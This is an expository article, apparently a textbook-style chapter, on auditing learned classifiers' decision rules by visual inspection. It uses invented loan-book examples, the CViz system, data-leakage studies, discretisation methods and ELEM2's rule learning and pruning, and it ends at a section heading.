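# Visual inspection as a method for auditing the decision rules of learned classifiers

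## What a visual audit of a classifier looks for

A classifier is a program that assigns each new case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "will repay" or "will default" for a loan application, or "benign" or "malignant" for a mole. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, works out its rules from labelled past cases, and the people who rely on the program may know little more about it than how often it was right. Visual inspection is one way to find out more. An auditor displays the data, the steps that prepared them, the learning process and the finished rules, and looks for anything that should not be there.

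### The basic terms, in one loan book

Lending makes a convenient example. Guestrin (2022), in *Decision Trees*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, starts from a loan application on which the lender knows the applicant's credit history (excellent, good or fair), income, the term of the loan and some personal information. Each of these recorded properties is a feature, also called an attribute. Suppose now, with invented numbers, that a lender has records of 1,000 finished loans, 200 of which ended in default. The lender sets 200 loans aside as test data, 40 defaults among them, and gives the other 800 to a learning algorithm as training data. The algorithm produces four lines:

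| Line | Rule | Training loans it decides | Correct | Test loans it decides | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IF credit history is fair AND term is five years THEN default | 100 | 85 | 25 | 21 |
| 2 | IF the application came by phone THEN default | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | IF income is between 31,000 and 31,500 AND term is three years THEN default | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Otherwise, repay | 656 | 617 | 163 | 152 |

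Each line is a decision rule, an IF-THEN statement whose conditions on features lead to a class. A rule's support is the number or share of cases that satisfy its conditions. The credit-history rule has a support of 100 of the 800 training loans, or 12.5%. Rule accuracy is the share of those cases that belong to the class the rule names, here 85%. The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* gives "confidence" as another name for rule accuracy and notes that adding a condition tends to raise accuracy and lower support. The income rule in line 3 is an extreme example, with 100% accuracy on the training data but a support of only four loans.

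The four lines form a rule list, in which the first rule that applies decides the outcome, so their order matters. The phone rule has an unwritten condition that line 1 did not apply. It therefore never decides the outcome for phone applicants with fair credit and a five-year term, because line 1 already covers them. The last line, the fallback rule, covers everyone left over. Textbooks call it the default rule, but in lending "default" also means failure to repay a loan.

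A rule set has no order, and several of its rules may apply to the same case. *Rule Learning in a Nutshell* (Fürnkranz, 2012) gives an example of 18 people described by education, marital status, sex and whether they have children, where the class is the kind of car each person drives. One of them, a married man with a university education and no children, falls under both a rule for sports cars and a rule for minis. The software needs a procedure for resolving the conflict, such as a vote weighted by rule accuracy, and anyone reading the rules has to know it too.

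A decision tree avoids the conflict. It is a branching sequence of tests, usually on one feature at a time, ending in leaves that each give a class. Each path from the root to a leaf can be read as a rule, and only one path fits any given case.

The test data are needed because a classifier's accuracy on its own training cases tends to overstate its accuracy on new ones. In his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Visualization for Knowledge Discovery*, Han (2001) lists three ways to estimate accuracy: reusing the training cases, holding back a separate test sample, and cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the cases into several parts, learns on all parts but one, tests on the part left out, and averages the results over every choice of that part. The loan list classifies 738 of 800 training loans correctly, about 92%, and 181 of 200 test loans, 90.5%. This small drop barely reflects the failure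 of the income rule, which got all four of its training loans right but both of its test loans wrong. Overall accuracy can hide the failure of a single rule, which is one reason to inspect the rules line by line.

### Three questions to ask of a rule

An auditor must find out whether a rule fits the data, whether the classifier really uses it, and whether it will hold for new cases. Auditing is difficult mostly because a rule can pass one of these tests and fail another.

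The income rule overfits: it matches its training data perfectly but fails on new cases. Nothing about lending explains why an income band 500 wide should matter; the algorithm made the rule because four defaulters fell within that band. The car example contains two milder cases of overfitting. A rule that predicts minis for single people with children is right about all four training cases it covers but wrong about one of two test cases. A rule that predicts minis for married people with a university education is right about both of its training cases but also wrong about one of two test cases. The sports-car rule misclassifies one of five training cases but is right about the only test case it covers. Fürnkranz concludes that a rule deserves more trust the more cases it covers and the more one-sided their classes are, which makes a perfect record on very few cases a warning sign.

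The phone rule is harder to catch because it is right about 80% of the time on both training and test loans. Suppose that, in the years the records come from, the lender's phone line took only applicants whom a branch had already turned down, and that the lender has since opened it to everyone. Applying by phone is then a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the class in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. The test loans cannot expose it because they come from the same years, when the restriction still applied. Someone who remembers the restriction might notice the problem immediately, which is probably the best argument for having a person inspect the classifier at all.

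A rule can also fit the data without being the rule the classifier uses. Suppose the lender replaces the list with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that can't be read as rules. The auditor plots the old loans, notices that most applicants with incomes under 20,000 defaulted, and concludes that the network rejects applicants for low income. The pattern is real, but the network may depend entirely on credit history and loan term, and low earners may tend to have fair credit histories and long loans. Studying the same loans more closely can't show which explanation is right, because both fit the data.

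The fallback shows the reverse. The classifier uses it for 656 of the 800 training loans, but the fallback labels 39 of the 160 training defaulters as good risks. As a result, the list catches only 76% of the defaults, even though it is right 92% of the time overall. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations of AI systems, calls for several measures of accuracy instead of only the standard average, and a lender who cares mainly about defaults would have reason to want them.

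*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) distinguishes predictive accuracy, which can be measured on a test set, from descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation captures the relationships a model has learned. Predictive accuracy helps show whether a rule fits and, to the extent that the test cases resemble future ones, whether it will hold. Descriptive accuracy concerns whether the classifier actually uses that rule. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) explains that descriptive errors, unlike predictive ones, arise after fitting, when someone analyses the finished model. A good test score therefore doesn't rule them out.

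### Where the stage-by-stage idea comes from

Someone who sees only the four finished lines can suspect the income rule but cannot tell how it got there. The idea of displaying every step goes back to Han and Cercone (2000), who worked on knowledge discovery, the search for useful patterns in large databases, and proposed a five-part model in *RuleViz*. In *Visualizing the process of knowledge discovery* (2000), they objected that most existing systems displayed either the original data or the discovered knowledge, but not the process that leads from one to the other.

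According to Han's thesis, programs such as Spotfire and VisDB drew the raw data, and users needed a good deal of background knowledge to work out the patterns themselves. Programs such as the Tree Visualizer from Silicon Graphics drew results without showing how they had come about. Purely algorithmic tools were no better, because they took data and settings from the user and returned a list of rules without showing how they had derived them. Han lists questions such a user might then have, similar to those an auditor would ask, including why the software cut the numerical features where it did, how it obtained the rules, and how well the rules predict.

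Han, An and Cercone applied the model to classification rules in *CViz*, an interactive program with five stages. The loan list shows roughly what an auditor could catch at each stage.

- **View the data.** CViz draws every case as a line across a row of vertical axes, one axis per feature. An auditor could find a feature with the same value in every record, an impossible age, or a class with hardly any cases. The crowding of phone applicants in the default class would also show here, early enough to ask somebody about the phone line.
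- **Reduce the data.** The user or the software drops features and cases that seem irrelevant or odd. The danger is a deletion that takes evidence with it. If somebody cleared away the few self-employed applicants as outliers, the classifier has learned nothing about the self-employed, and no later display will show the gap.
- **Preprocess the data.** The software fills in missing values and cuts numerical features into intervals (discretisation), so that rules can refer to them. In a system that learns from ready-made intervals, as CViz does, the band from 31,000 to 31,500 is a product of this stage. With cuts 10,000 apart, the income rule could not exist in that form.
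- **Learn the rules.** A learning algorithm builds each rule by adding conditions and may later prune some away. An auditor could see which condition came in on the strength of four loans, and whether the pruning step had a chance to remove it.
- **View the rules.** CViz draws each finished rule as a coloured strip across the same axes. Contradictory rules, rules with tiny support and conditions that make no sense to anyone who knows lending should all be visible at this point.

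In RuleViz, the user may swap the reduction and preprocessing stages and repeat them until the data look good enough. This flexibility helps someone exploring a database, but it makes auditing harder because the auditor needs a record of every round, including those the user abandoned.

Han and colleagues built CViz to let users take part in discovering knowledge and understand the results, so auditing is a second use of the system. Users can delete features that do not interest them and divide numeric values into intervals by whichever method they prefer. In an audit, those choices also need checking, preferably by someone who did not make them. In the published trials, the team ran CViz on two standard data sets and an artificial one, displayed the resulting rules, and judged the program helpful for understanding how a classifier learns. They did not ask anyone to find a fault, so the trials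 do not show how many faults a viewer would miss.

### Readable classifiers, substitutes and verdicts

An auditor can read rule sets, rule lists and small decision trees directly, because the display shows the classifier itself. To check whether the classifier really uses a rule, the auditor looks at the order of the rules or how the software resolves conflicts between them. However, *Decision Rules* describes such models as easy to interpret only if the features are intelligible, the conditions are short and there are few rules.

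Other classifiers, especially neural networks, have to be inspected through a substitute. This may be a readable model fitted to imitate the classifier's outputs (a surrogate) or a set of charts showing how the outputs change with the inputs. The auditor has to establish how closely the substitute matches the original (its fidelity) before trusting anything read off it. Han and colleagues recognized this limit early, expecting CViz to adapt easily to other rule-learning algorithms but doubting that its parallel axes would suit decision trees or neural networks.

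The two routes risk different kinds of error. According to *Interpretable machine learning*, a simpler model keeps descriptive accuracy high but sometimes predicts less well on complex data. Extracting information from a trained model doesn't change its predictions, but the resulting description may be inaccurate.

An auditor can reach four verdicts on a rule: accept, correct, reject, or cannot tell. The first three have a precedent in CVizT, a sister program described in Han's thesis, in which users build rules by hand. The software discards any new rule whose accuracy falls below a set threshold, 80% in one of Han's illustrations. The user then keeps or deletes each remaining rule, and deleting a rule returns its cases to the pool for another attempt. CVizT has no "cannot tell" because a rule either joins the classifier or does not, but an auditor needs that verdict when a rule has few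 test cases. The income rule got both of its test loans wrong, but a rule that is right half the time would do the same in one trial out of four.

For the rest of the loan list, the auditor accepts line 1 and corrects the fallback, perhaps by adding rules for the defaulters it lets through. The auditor rejects the phone rule if the lender confirms the story about the phone line, and marks it "cannot tell" if nobody there remembers. If the lender does confirm it, rejecting the rule is the right decision, even though it worsens every figure computed from the old loans. The rule's loans drop to the lines below, and if none of them fits the income band, the fallback passes them all as good risks. Missed defaults in the training data rise from 39 to 71, and accuracy on the test loans falls from 90.5% to 87.5%.

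## Checking the data and its preparation

Two of the faults in the loan list, the phone rule and the income rule, came from the data or its preparation. Schelter writes in *Navigating Data Errors in Machine Learning Pipelines* that data errors typically start in the early stages of a pipeline (the chain of steps from raw records to a trained model) but often become visible only in later ones.

### Reading parallel coordinates

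CViz draws the raw data in parallel coordinates, a chart made of equally spaced vertical axes. Each record is a line that crosses every axis at the height of the record's value. According to Han and colleagues, the program can also attach the minimum, maximum, mean and variance to a numerical axis. Categories need numbers before they can be plotted, so red, green, blue and yellow might become 0, 1, 2 and 3. That order is arbitrary, so the upward or downward slope of a line towards a colour axis means nothing.

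An invented record has Age 45, Audit "pass", Score 2.5, Color red and class "bad". If the Age axis runs from 0 to 120, the record's line starts a little over a third of the way up. It then goes through "pass", crosses the Score axis (0 to 10) a quarter of the way up, goes through "red" and ends at "bad".

When all the lines pass through one point on an axis, the feature has the same value in every record. A stretch of axis with only a few lines contains rare values or errors. If many lines meet at exactly 99 on an age axis, a clerk may have typed 99 for "unknown". Roughly parallel lines between two neighbouring numerical axes mean that the features rise together, and lines that cross in an X mean that one falls as the other rises.

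The chart shows relations between neighbouring axes best, so an auditor should rearrange the axes a few times before concluding that two features are unrelated. Lines that meet at a shared value such as "red" cannot be traced past that point unless each class has its own colour. Identical records appear as one line, so a data set full of duplicates can look clean.

### Deleting features and records

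Han works through an artificial data set of 160 records with faults he introduced himself. Age is a whole number from 0 to 120, Score is a number from 0 to 10, Audit is "pass" or "fail", and Color is red, blue, yellow or green. A record belongs to the class "bad" if Age is above 30 and at most 60, Score is above 1.5 and at most 3.5, and Color is red or yellow. Otherwise it is "good". Han gave every record the Audit value "pass" and added 10 noise records, using Age values above 90 and Score values above 5 as the noise ranges.

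Both faults are easy to see in parallel coordinates. All 160 lines cross the Audit axis at "pass", so the user deletes that feature with a double click. Very few lines reach the top quarter of the Age axis or the top half of the Score axis. The user marks those stretches with the mouse and removes every record whose line crosses them. The two steps leave 150 records and three features besides the class.

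Han knew that both deletions were right. An auditor looking at the same picture of real data would not know this, and should first ask why nobody failed the audit. Failures may be impossible, or someone may have exported only the cases that passed. If only passing cases were exported, deleting the feature does no harm on the old data, but the classifier will later treat a failed audit exactly like a passed one.

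Han's advice goes further and becomes risky when he allows the user to delete a feature because all but a few records share one value. Suppose that 12 of 1,000 loans have a fraud warning and 11 of those 12 ended in default. On the chart, the 12 lines look like stray marks beside the other 988, yet a rule predicting default from the warning would be 92% accurate.

CViz can also choose the features itself. It samples records at random, compares each one with its nearest neighbour in the same class and its nearest neighbours in other classes, and gives a feature a high score if its values differ between classes but agree within them. It then keeps the highest-scoring features. Unless the user sets the number to keep, it depends on the size of the display window, so an auditor may find a feature missing because the window was small.

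In Han's data, the deleted records with ages over 90 didn't describe real people. In a lender's records, an age of 97 might be a typing error for 79, a code for a missing value or a customer's true age. An error should be corrected and a code marked as a missing value, but a real customer's record should be kept. The lack of other lines nearby isn't enough to tell which of these applies, since any small group produces a sparse stretch of axis.

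It is easier to find out how the classifier will treat such a person. One of the rules CViz later learns from the 150 records assigns everyone over 60 to the good class, with no upper age limit. A 95-year-old would therefore be classed as good, although the records include no one over 90. That agrees with the rule Han used to build the data, but real data come with no such rule to check against. A cautious lender might have a human review any applicant outside the range of the training data.

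To do that, someone has to remember the range, which the display makes easy to forget. After the deletion, Age runs from 0 to 90 and Score from 0 to 5, so the line for the invented 45-year-old with a Score of 2.5 now crosses both axes halfway up. The new chart looks full from top to bottom, so the auditor also needs the earlier chart to compare the ranges.

Deleting awkward cases can also inflate the test score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, mention a study on predicting autism that excluded borderline cases. These are often the hardest to diagnose, and without them the test set no longer represented the people its claims were about. Similarly, if a lender removes unusual applicants before setting test loans aside, the test accuracy applies only to ordinary applicants.

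### Filling a gap with the answer

Han lists several ways to handle missing values. One is to drop every record that has a gap, as three of his four programs do. This is simple, but it also discards the values those records do have, which does the most harm in a small data set. Another is to treat "unknown" as a value, although the unknown values may have little in common.

CViz fills in missing values according to a record's class. If a record in the "good" class has no Color, for example, CViz enters the most common colour among the records in that class. It discards records whose class is missing. CN2, an older rule-learning program, enters the most common value across all classes. CViz's method is more refined, but it uses the class to fill in features from which the classifier is supposed to predict the class.

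In an invented example, a lender has 20 finished loans, 10 repaid and 10 in default, and knows whether the borrower owned or rented a home for half of each group. Among these known cases, three of the five repayers were owners and three of the five defaulters were tenants. CViz's method would enter "owner" for the five repayers whose status is missing and "tenant" for the five such defaulters.

| Records | Repaid, owner | Repaid, tenant | Default, owner | Default, tenant | Correct if tenants default and owners repay |
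|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing recorded | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Housing filled in | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| All | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 of 20 |

Housing predicted repayment correctly only 60% of the time, and filling the gaps raised that to 80% without adding any information. The lender can't fill gaps this way for new applicants, because their class isn't known yet. CN2's method would give all ten gaps the same value, and the rule would then be right for five of them, or 11 of 20 overall. If half of the new applicants also leave the question blank, the lender should expect the rule to be right about 55% of the time.

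How this fault shows up depends on how the gaps in the test loans were filled. If the lender fills gaps by class in the training loans but ignores class in the test loans, accuracy drops sharply from training to test, which reveals the fault. If someone filled the whole table by class before splitting it, accuracy is about 80% on both sets, and the fault appears only once the classifier is in use.

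An auditor can find it sooner by drawing the filled-in values in a separate colour. Real housing data would scatter, but here every filled-in repayer runs through "owner" and every filled-in defaulter through "tenant". The auditor can also compute each rule's accuracy separately on recorded and filled-in values. If a feature predicts better where its values were filled in, the filling almost certainly used the class. The fix is to compute the filling values from the training records alone, without using the class, and to apply those same values to the test records and new cases.

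*(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2021) identifies this problem in a study of civil war prediction by Muchlinski and colleagues. The study had reported that random forests, which combine many decision trees, vastly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, including every value for 70 of the 90 variables. Muchlinski's team had filled these gaps with a procedure that used the training and test data together, including the test outcomes. As a result, most of the test set consisted of filled-in values that repeated the patterns in the training data.

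Two published critiques of the study had missed the error, and it remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in reply. Two other teams then reused the filled-in data and reported similar successes, which looked like independent confirmation. Habit may partly explain the error. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that researchers who want to explain past events, rather than predict new ones, routinely fill gaps across the whole data set.

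### How often leakage happens, and whether anyone can see it

This kind of fault is called data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan define it as a spurious relationship between the features and the outcome that arises from data collection, sampling or preparation. It usually makes a model look better than it is. For their 2023 survey, they gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields. Every review reported leakage, and together the reviews found errors in 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, including preparing the training and test data together, using both to choose features, and leaving copies of the same record in both.

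The two researchers keep a running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024 it had grown to 41 reviews across 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) still cites that total. Ten of the 41 reviews report the error found in the civil-war study, preparing training and test data together, and nine report another error, choosing features using both sets. CViz's automatic feature selection could cause the second error, because it uses the classes to score the features.

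These figures don't measure the share of all papers with leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found errors. They present their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. Rates vary widely between reviews. One review of legal research found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers, and one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122.

Kapoor and Narayanan also measured how leakage affected the results of the civil-war papers. Of the 12 with complete code and data, four contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth, on a scale where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

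An auditor could have seen some of this in a chart. One of the four papers predicted civil war using variables that recorded civil wars in other data sets. In a parallel coordinates plot with such a variable next to the outcome, nearly all the lines would connect "war" to "war" and "peace" to "peace". The survey also describes a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. A feature that separates the classes almost perfectly deserves suspicion, but deciding whether it would be available at the time of prediction requires knowledge of the subject.

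Other kinds of leakage are much harder to see. If the test set contains a copy of a training record, the copy's line coincides with the original's, and a finished table does not show whether someone filled in missing values before or after the split. None of the errors in the four papers was apparent from the text, and Kapoor and Narayanan found them by reading the code. They propose that researchers answer a sheet of 21 questions about how they kept the test data separate, why each feature is legitimate and whether the test set represents the cases of interest. In their own trial, the sheet would have exposed the errors in all four papers. But it depends on truthful answers, which a reader can't check without the code and data.

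### Cutting numbers into intervals

CViz learns from ready-made intervals, so poorly placed cuts can hide a real pattern or create a false one from a few cases. The program offers three ways to place the cuts.

Equal length makes all intervals equally wide, which is easy to understand but ignores where the values lie. Han and colleagues warn that it can miss many useful rules. Equal depth puts roughly the same number of records into each interval. CViz does this by assigning the values to pixels of the display window and adding pixels to each interval until it contains enough records. It never splits a pixel. In a window 600 pixels high, with incomes from 0 to 600,000, each pixel covers 1,000, so no cut can separate 31,000 from 31,500. Han and colleagues acknowledge that intervals can become very uneven when most of the data fall in a few pixels, especially in a small window. The size of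 the window can therefore affect the cuts as well as the choice of features.

The entropy-based method looks at the classes. Entropy measures how mixed a group of records is:

Ent(S) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here S is the group and pⱼ is the share of its records that belong to class j. With two classes, the entropy is 0 if all the records belong to one class and 1 if they divide evenly. A cut at the value T splits S into the records below it, S₁, and those above it, S₂. The score of the cut is the average entropy of the two parts, weighted by their sizes:

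E(T) = (size of S₁ ÷ size of S) × Ent(S₁) + (size of S₂ ÷ size of S) × Ent(S₂)

A low score means that the cut separates the classes well.

Suppose eight borrowers have incomes, in thousands, of 18, 20, 22, 25, 28, 31, 36 and 90. The borrowers earning 18, 20, 22 and 31 defaulted, and the other four repaid, so the entropy before any cut is 1. Han cites a proof by Fayyad and Irani that the best cut always lies between two neighbouring records of different classes. The only cuts to try are therefore between 22 and 25, between 28 and 31, and between 31 and 36.

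A cut at 23.5 puts three defaulters below it, with an entropy of 0. Above it are one defaulter and four repayers, with an entropy of −(0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8), or 0.722. The score is 3/8 × 0 + 5/8 × 0.722 = 0.451. The cuts at 29.5 and 33.5 score 0.951 and 0.689, so 23.5 is the best. The other two methods would have cut the same eight incomes elsewhere:

| Method | Cut | Below the cut | Above the cut | Score |
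|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 54 | 4 defaults, 3 repaid | 1 repaid | 0.862 |
| Equal depth | 26.5 | 3 defaults, 1 repaid | 1 default, 3 repaid | 0.811 |
| Entropy-based | 23.5 | 3 defaults | 1 default, 4 repaid | 0.451 |

A single high earner ruins the equal-length cut by stretching the range so far that seven of the eight borrowers end up together.

Han compared the methods on five data sets, allowing at most 10 intervals per feature and learning rules with the same algorithm each time. The Iris data describe 150 flowers, the Glass data come from forensic work, and the Bupa data concern liver disorders. The accuracy of the learned rules was as follows:

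| Data set | Equal length | Equal depth | Entropy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 89.23% | 92.98% | 92.69% |
| Monk | 91.23% | 93.12% | 94.38% |
| Iris | 81.45% | 94.22% | 94.67% |
| Glass | 62.54% | 73.44% | 72.88% |
| Bupa | 56.46% | 67.76% | 66.93% |

The equal-length method ranks last in every comparison, while the other two methods perform almost equally well. On the Iris data, it scores about 13 percentage points below the other two. All three methods produce eight rules there, so counting the rules would not reveal the difference.

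Accuracy in the Monk row varies by about three points, even though Han describes the Monk data as having only discrete features, which leaves nothing to cut. The thesis doesn't explain this. If differences of that size can arise without any cutting, the gap of less than four points on the artificial data proves little, but the gaps on Iris, Glass and Bupa are at least three times as large.

Some intervals may not be sensible even when average accuracy is good. CViz's entropy-based procedure sets the number of cuts from the numbers of classes and distinct values. For two classes and 800 different incomes, the formula gives about 19 cuts. It divides the range into about seven stretches, gives each a quota of cuts according to how often the class changes there, and picks the places with the best scores. Because it scores each place separately, and neighbouring places have similar scores, it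 may well choose two cuts very close together, which is one way an income band 500 wide could get into a rule. The procedure also uses the classes, so the cuts must be placed without using the test records.

An auditor does better to look at how many records lie in each interval, and to check whether a rule still holds when another method sets the cuts, than to move the cuts by eye. CViz lets users drag the cuts, but Han reports that people seldom did so in his experiments and that changing the algorithm's cuts reduced accuracy.

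### Recording what each step removes

Data in working systems is messier than the data sets in Han's trials. *Automated Provenance-Based Screening of ML Data Preparation Pipelines* (Schelter, Guha and Grafberger, 2024) contrasts the static, ready-made data of academic studies with real applications, which combine data from several sources and then filter and encode it. An auditor who looks only at the final table cannot see these steps.

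A filter can do a lot of damage there. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lender has 1,000 applications, 200 of them from self-employed people, and the code keeps only applicants with two payslips on file.

| After this step | Records | Self-employed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the applications | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Remove duplicates | 980 | 196 | 20.0% |
| Keep applicants with two payslips | 775 | 30 | 3.9% |
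| Fill the remaining gaps | 775 | 30 | 3.9% |

The payslip filter removes 5% of the employees and 85% of the self-employed, most of whom don't have payslips. Self-employment doesn't appear in the line of code, so a reader would probably see a sensible rule about documents. The total falls by about a fifth, which might pass for ordinary cleaning. The fault is obvious only when somebody computes the last column after every step.

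*mlinspect*, by Grafberger, Guha and colleagues, presents a program of the same name that automates this. The program reads a pipeline's Python code, works out the sequence of operations, and adds code that traces how each operation changes properties such as the proportions of sensitive groups (*Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, 2024). It carries notes about each record from step to step, even when the steps use different software libraries. Users state the checks they want, and the program looks for technical bias that preparation steps may introduce, which *Data distribution debugging in machine learning pipelines* (2022) calls data distribution bugs.

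A change in proportions is not always a fault. If the lender has stopped offering loans to self-employed people, the filter may be correct. Proportions can also stay the same while the data get worse, for example if a step removes every self-employed defaulter and an equal share of the employees. It therefore makes sense to track the class proportions within each group as well as the group's size. Grafberger and colleagues accept that nobody can fully automate bias detection.

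*mlwhatif*, by Grafberger, Guha and colleagues, supports what-if analyses of a pipeline without new code for each one. An auditor might use it to see how the classifier would have turned out without the payslip filter. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) describes a system that keeps a history of individual records and can show how a step changed the spread of a feature. In one of its test cases, taken from an online forum, a user could not understand why a model's accuracy was wrongly high, and the cause was an imbalance in the input data. The loan book has a mild form of the same problem, since a program that approved everyone would be right 80% of the time.

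More recent work has concentrated on leakage. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) proposes XProv, which would track data across several libraries. Before the data are split into training and test sets, XProv could permit only "row-wise" operations, which change a record using only that record's own values. In the paper's sample table of four people, one has no entry for the number of children. XProv would allow converting everyone's age to months, but not filling that gap with the most common number, because that number depends on the other people's records.

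*LeakageDetector* (2025) introduces a code-editor plugin that finds leakage and helps correct it. Its successor, described in *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), works on notebooks, the documents combining code and results in which much data analysis is done, and uses a language model to suggest repairs. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* takes a stricter approach, in which the software blocks a leaking step when the code calls it. It argues that language models now write pipelines faster than people can review them, so warnings that someone has to read are no longer enough.

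That is a good argument for blocking the errors a machine can recognise, but an auditor is still needed. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* limits its guarantee to the cases its rules cover and leaves fairness to other methods. The payslip filter would pass a row-wise check, since its result for each applicant depends only on that person's documents. The phone feature would also pass, since nobody filtered, filled or cut it.

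## Following a rule as it is learned

Any fault left after data preparation passes to the learner, which may turn it into a rule or add faults of its own. CViz leaves learning to a separate program, which An and Cercone describe in *ELEM2*. A person can follow ELEM2's steps with a pocket calculator, but CViz doesn't display them. According to Han, CViz writes the records and settings to one file, ELEM2 writes its rules to another, and CViz reads the rules back. CViz therefore shows the intervals and then the finished rules, so an auditor who wants to see how a rule was built needs a log from the learner.

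### Adding conditions

ELEM2 learns rules for one class at a time. For the class "bad", it starts with a rule that has no conditions and so covers every record. It scores each possible condition, adds the best one, and sets aside the records that fail it. It repeats this until the rule covers only bad records. It then prunes the rule, removes the records the rule covers, and starts another rule for the bad records that remain. When none are left, it restores the full data and moves on to the next class.

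The score of a condition av (short for attribute-value pair) for a class C is

score = P(av) × (P(C|av) − P(C))

P(av) is the share of records that meet the condition, P(C) is the share that belong to the class, and P(C|av) is the share of the class among the records that meet the condition. A condition scores well if it covers many records and the class is much more common among them than among all records.

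An invented data set with the same design as Han's artificial one has 150 records, 30 of them bad, so P(C) is 0.2. The condition "age 30 to 60" covers 50 records, including all 30 bad ones, and scores 50/150 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.133. The condition "red or yellow" covers 75 records, also including all 30 bad ones, and scores 75/150 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.10. The age condition scores higher, so ELEM2 adds it to the rule first and then rescores the other conditions on the 50 records it covers.

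| Round | Records still covered | Age 30 to 60 | Red or yellow | Score 1.5 to 3.5 | Condition added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150, of which 30 bad | 0.133 | 0.100 | 0.080 | Age |
| 2 | 50, of which 30 bad | – | 0.168 | 0.120 | Color |
| 3 | 36, of which 30 bad | – | – | 0.139 | Score |

After the third round the rule covers 30 records, all bad, and ELEM2 stops adding conditions.

A condition and its opposite have scores of equal size and opposite sign, so ELEM2 computes only one of them. "Age outside 30 to 60" would score −0.133. For colours, ELEM2 starts with a single value such as red, then adds yellow if yellow scores at least as well on the records red does not cover. An and Cercone's version gives numerical conditions only one limit, such as "Age at most 60", so the age interval would take two rounds. CViz treats each interval as a category and can add it in one round.

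ELEM2 never goes back to try a different first condition. If two conditions score almost the same, a few records determine which one is added to the rule, and every later choice depends on it. An auditor could find these close choices in a log that includes the runner-up's score.

An and Cercone put P(av) into the score because they prefer a rule that is 95% accurate on 1,000 cases to one that is right about a single case. In the loan list, the conditions of the income rule would together score 4/800 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.004, compared with 0.081 for fair credit history with a five-year term. However, a low score only delays a rule that covers few cases, because ELEM2 keeps generating rules until it has covered every default, and the last rules are based on only a few stray defaulters.

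The exception is what An and Cercone call the unlearnable region. Suppose ten applicants have identical features and one of them defaulted. Defaults are rarer in this group (10%) than in the loan book as a whole (20%), so ELEM2 doesn't try to cover that default. An auditor should ask for a list of such cases, because no rule describes them.

### Pruning a rule

Because ELEM2 adds conditions until a rule makes no mistakes, one wrong label can produce a useless condition. Pruning is meant to remove it. ELEM2 measures the quality of a rule R as

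quality = log [P(R|C)(1 − P(R|not C)) / (P(R|not C)(1 − P(R|C)))]

P(R|C) is the share of the class that the rule covers, and P(R|not C) is the share of all other records that it covers. ELEM2 goes through the conditions in reverse order and drops any whose removal doesn't lower the rule's quality.

Suppose that a clerk entered one of the 30 bad records as good. The rule with three conditions now covers 29 bad records and one good one, so ELEM2 adds a fourth, "Score above 1.8", which excludes the mislabelled record along with five bad ones. The formula fails at this point. The rule covers no good records, so P(R|not C) is 0 and the fraction divides by zero. An and Cercone don't give a remedy. A common one in statistics is to add half a case to each of the four counts, which gives these values (with natural logarithms):

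| Rule | Bad covered | Bad missed | Good covered | Good left out | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | 24 | 5 | 0 | 121 | 6.99 |
| Without "Score above 1.8" | 29 | 0 | 1 | 120 | 8.46 |
| Also without "Score 1.5 to 3.5" | 29 | 0 | 7 | 114 | 6.80 |

Pruning removes the fourth condition because this raises the rule's quality, and keeps the next one because removing it would lower the quality. Accuracy on the training data falls from 100% to 97%, but the pruned rule is correct, and its only apparent error comes from the clerk's mistake.

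The division by zero also affects how rules rank by quality. The income rule covers four defaulters and no repayers, so without a correction its quality is infinite and it ranks first. With the extra half cases, its quality is 3.61, slightly below the credit-history rule's 3.82.

### Rules learned from data with a known answer

Han reports one rule for the bad class and three for the good class on the 150 cleaned records of his artificial data. The rule for the bad class has the three conditions he used to build the data. The rules for the good class also match his design. They cover everyone aged 30 or under or over 60, everyone with a Score of at most 1.5 or above 3.5, and everyone whose Color is neither red nor yellow.

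Two other numbers in the thesis don't quite match the rest of its account. CViz displays the bad rule among those with an accuracy between 90% and 95%, although a rule identical to the one used to label the records should always be right. Han's comparison of discretisation methods lists six rules for the artificial data instead of four. He explains neither number. The learned cuts may lie slightly off the true limits, or the comparison may have used the records before cleaning.

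An and Cercone ran ELEM2 on the three Monk problems, artificial tasks about robots with six features. On the task where about 5% of the training labels were wrong, its rules classified 96.3% of the test robots correctly. Their accuracy fell to 78.7% on the task where a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its six features have their first value. The other two learners in the comparison scored 75.7% and 64.8% on that task. Writing "exactly two of six" as IF-THEN rules takes 15 rules with six conditions each, and none of the learners found them. An auditor reading ELEM2's rules for this task would see nothing odd in any single rule, even though the rules are wrong about one robot in five.

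### When rules conflict or none applies

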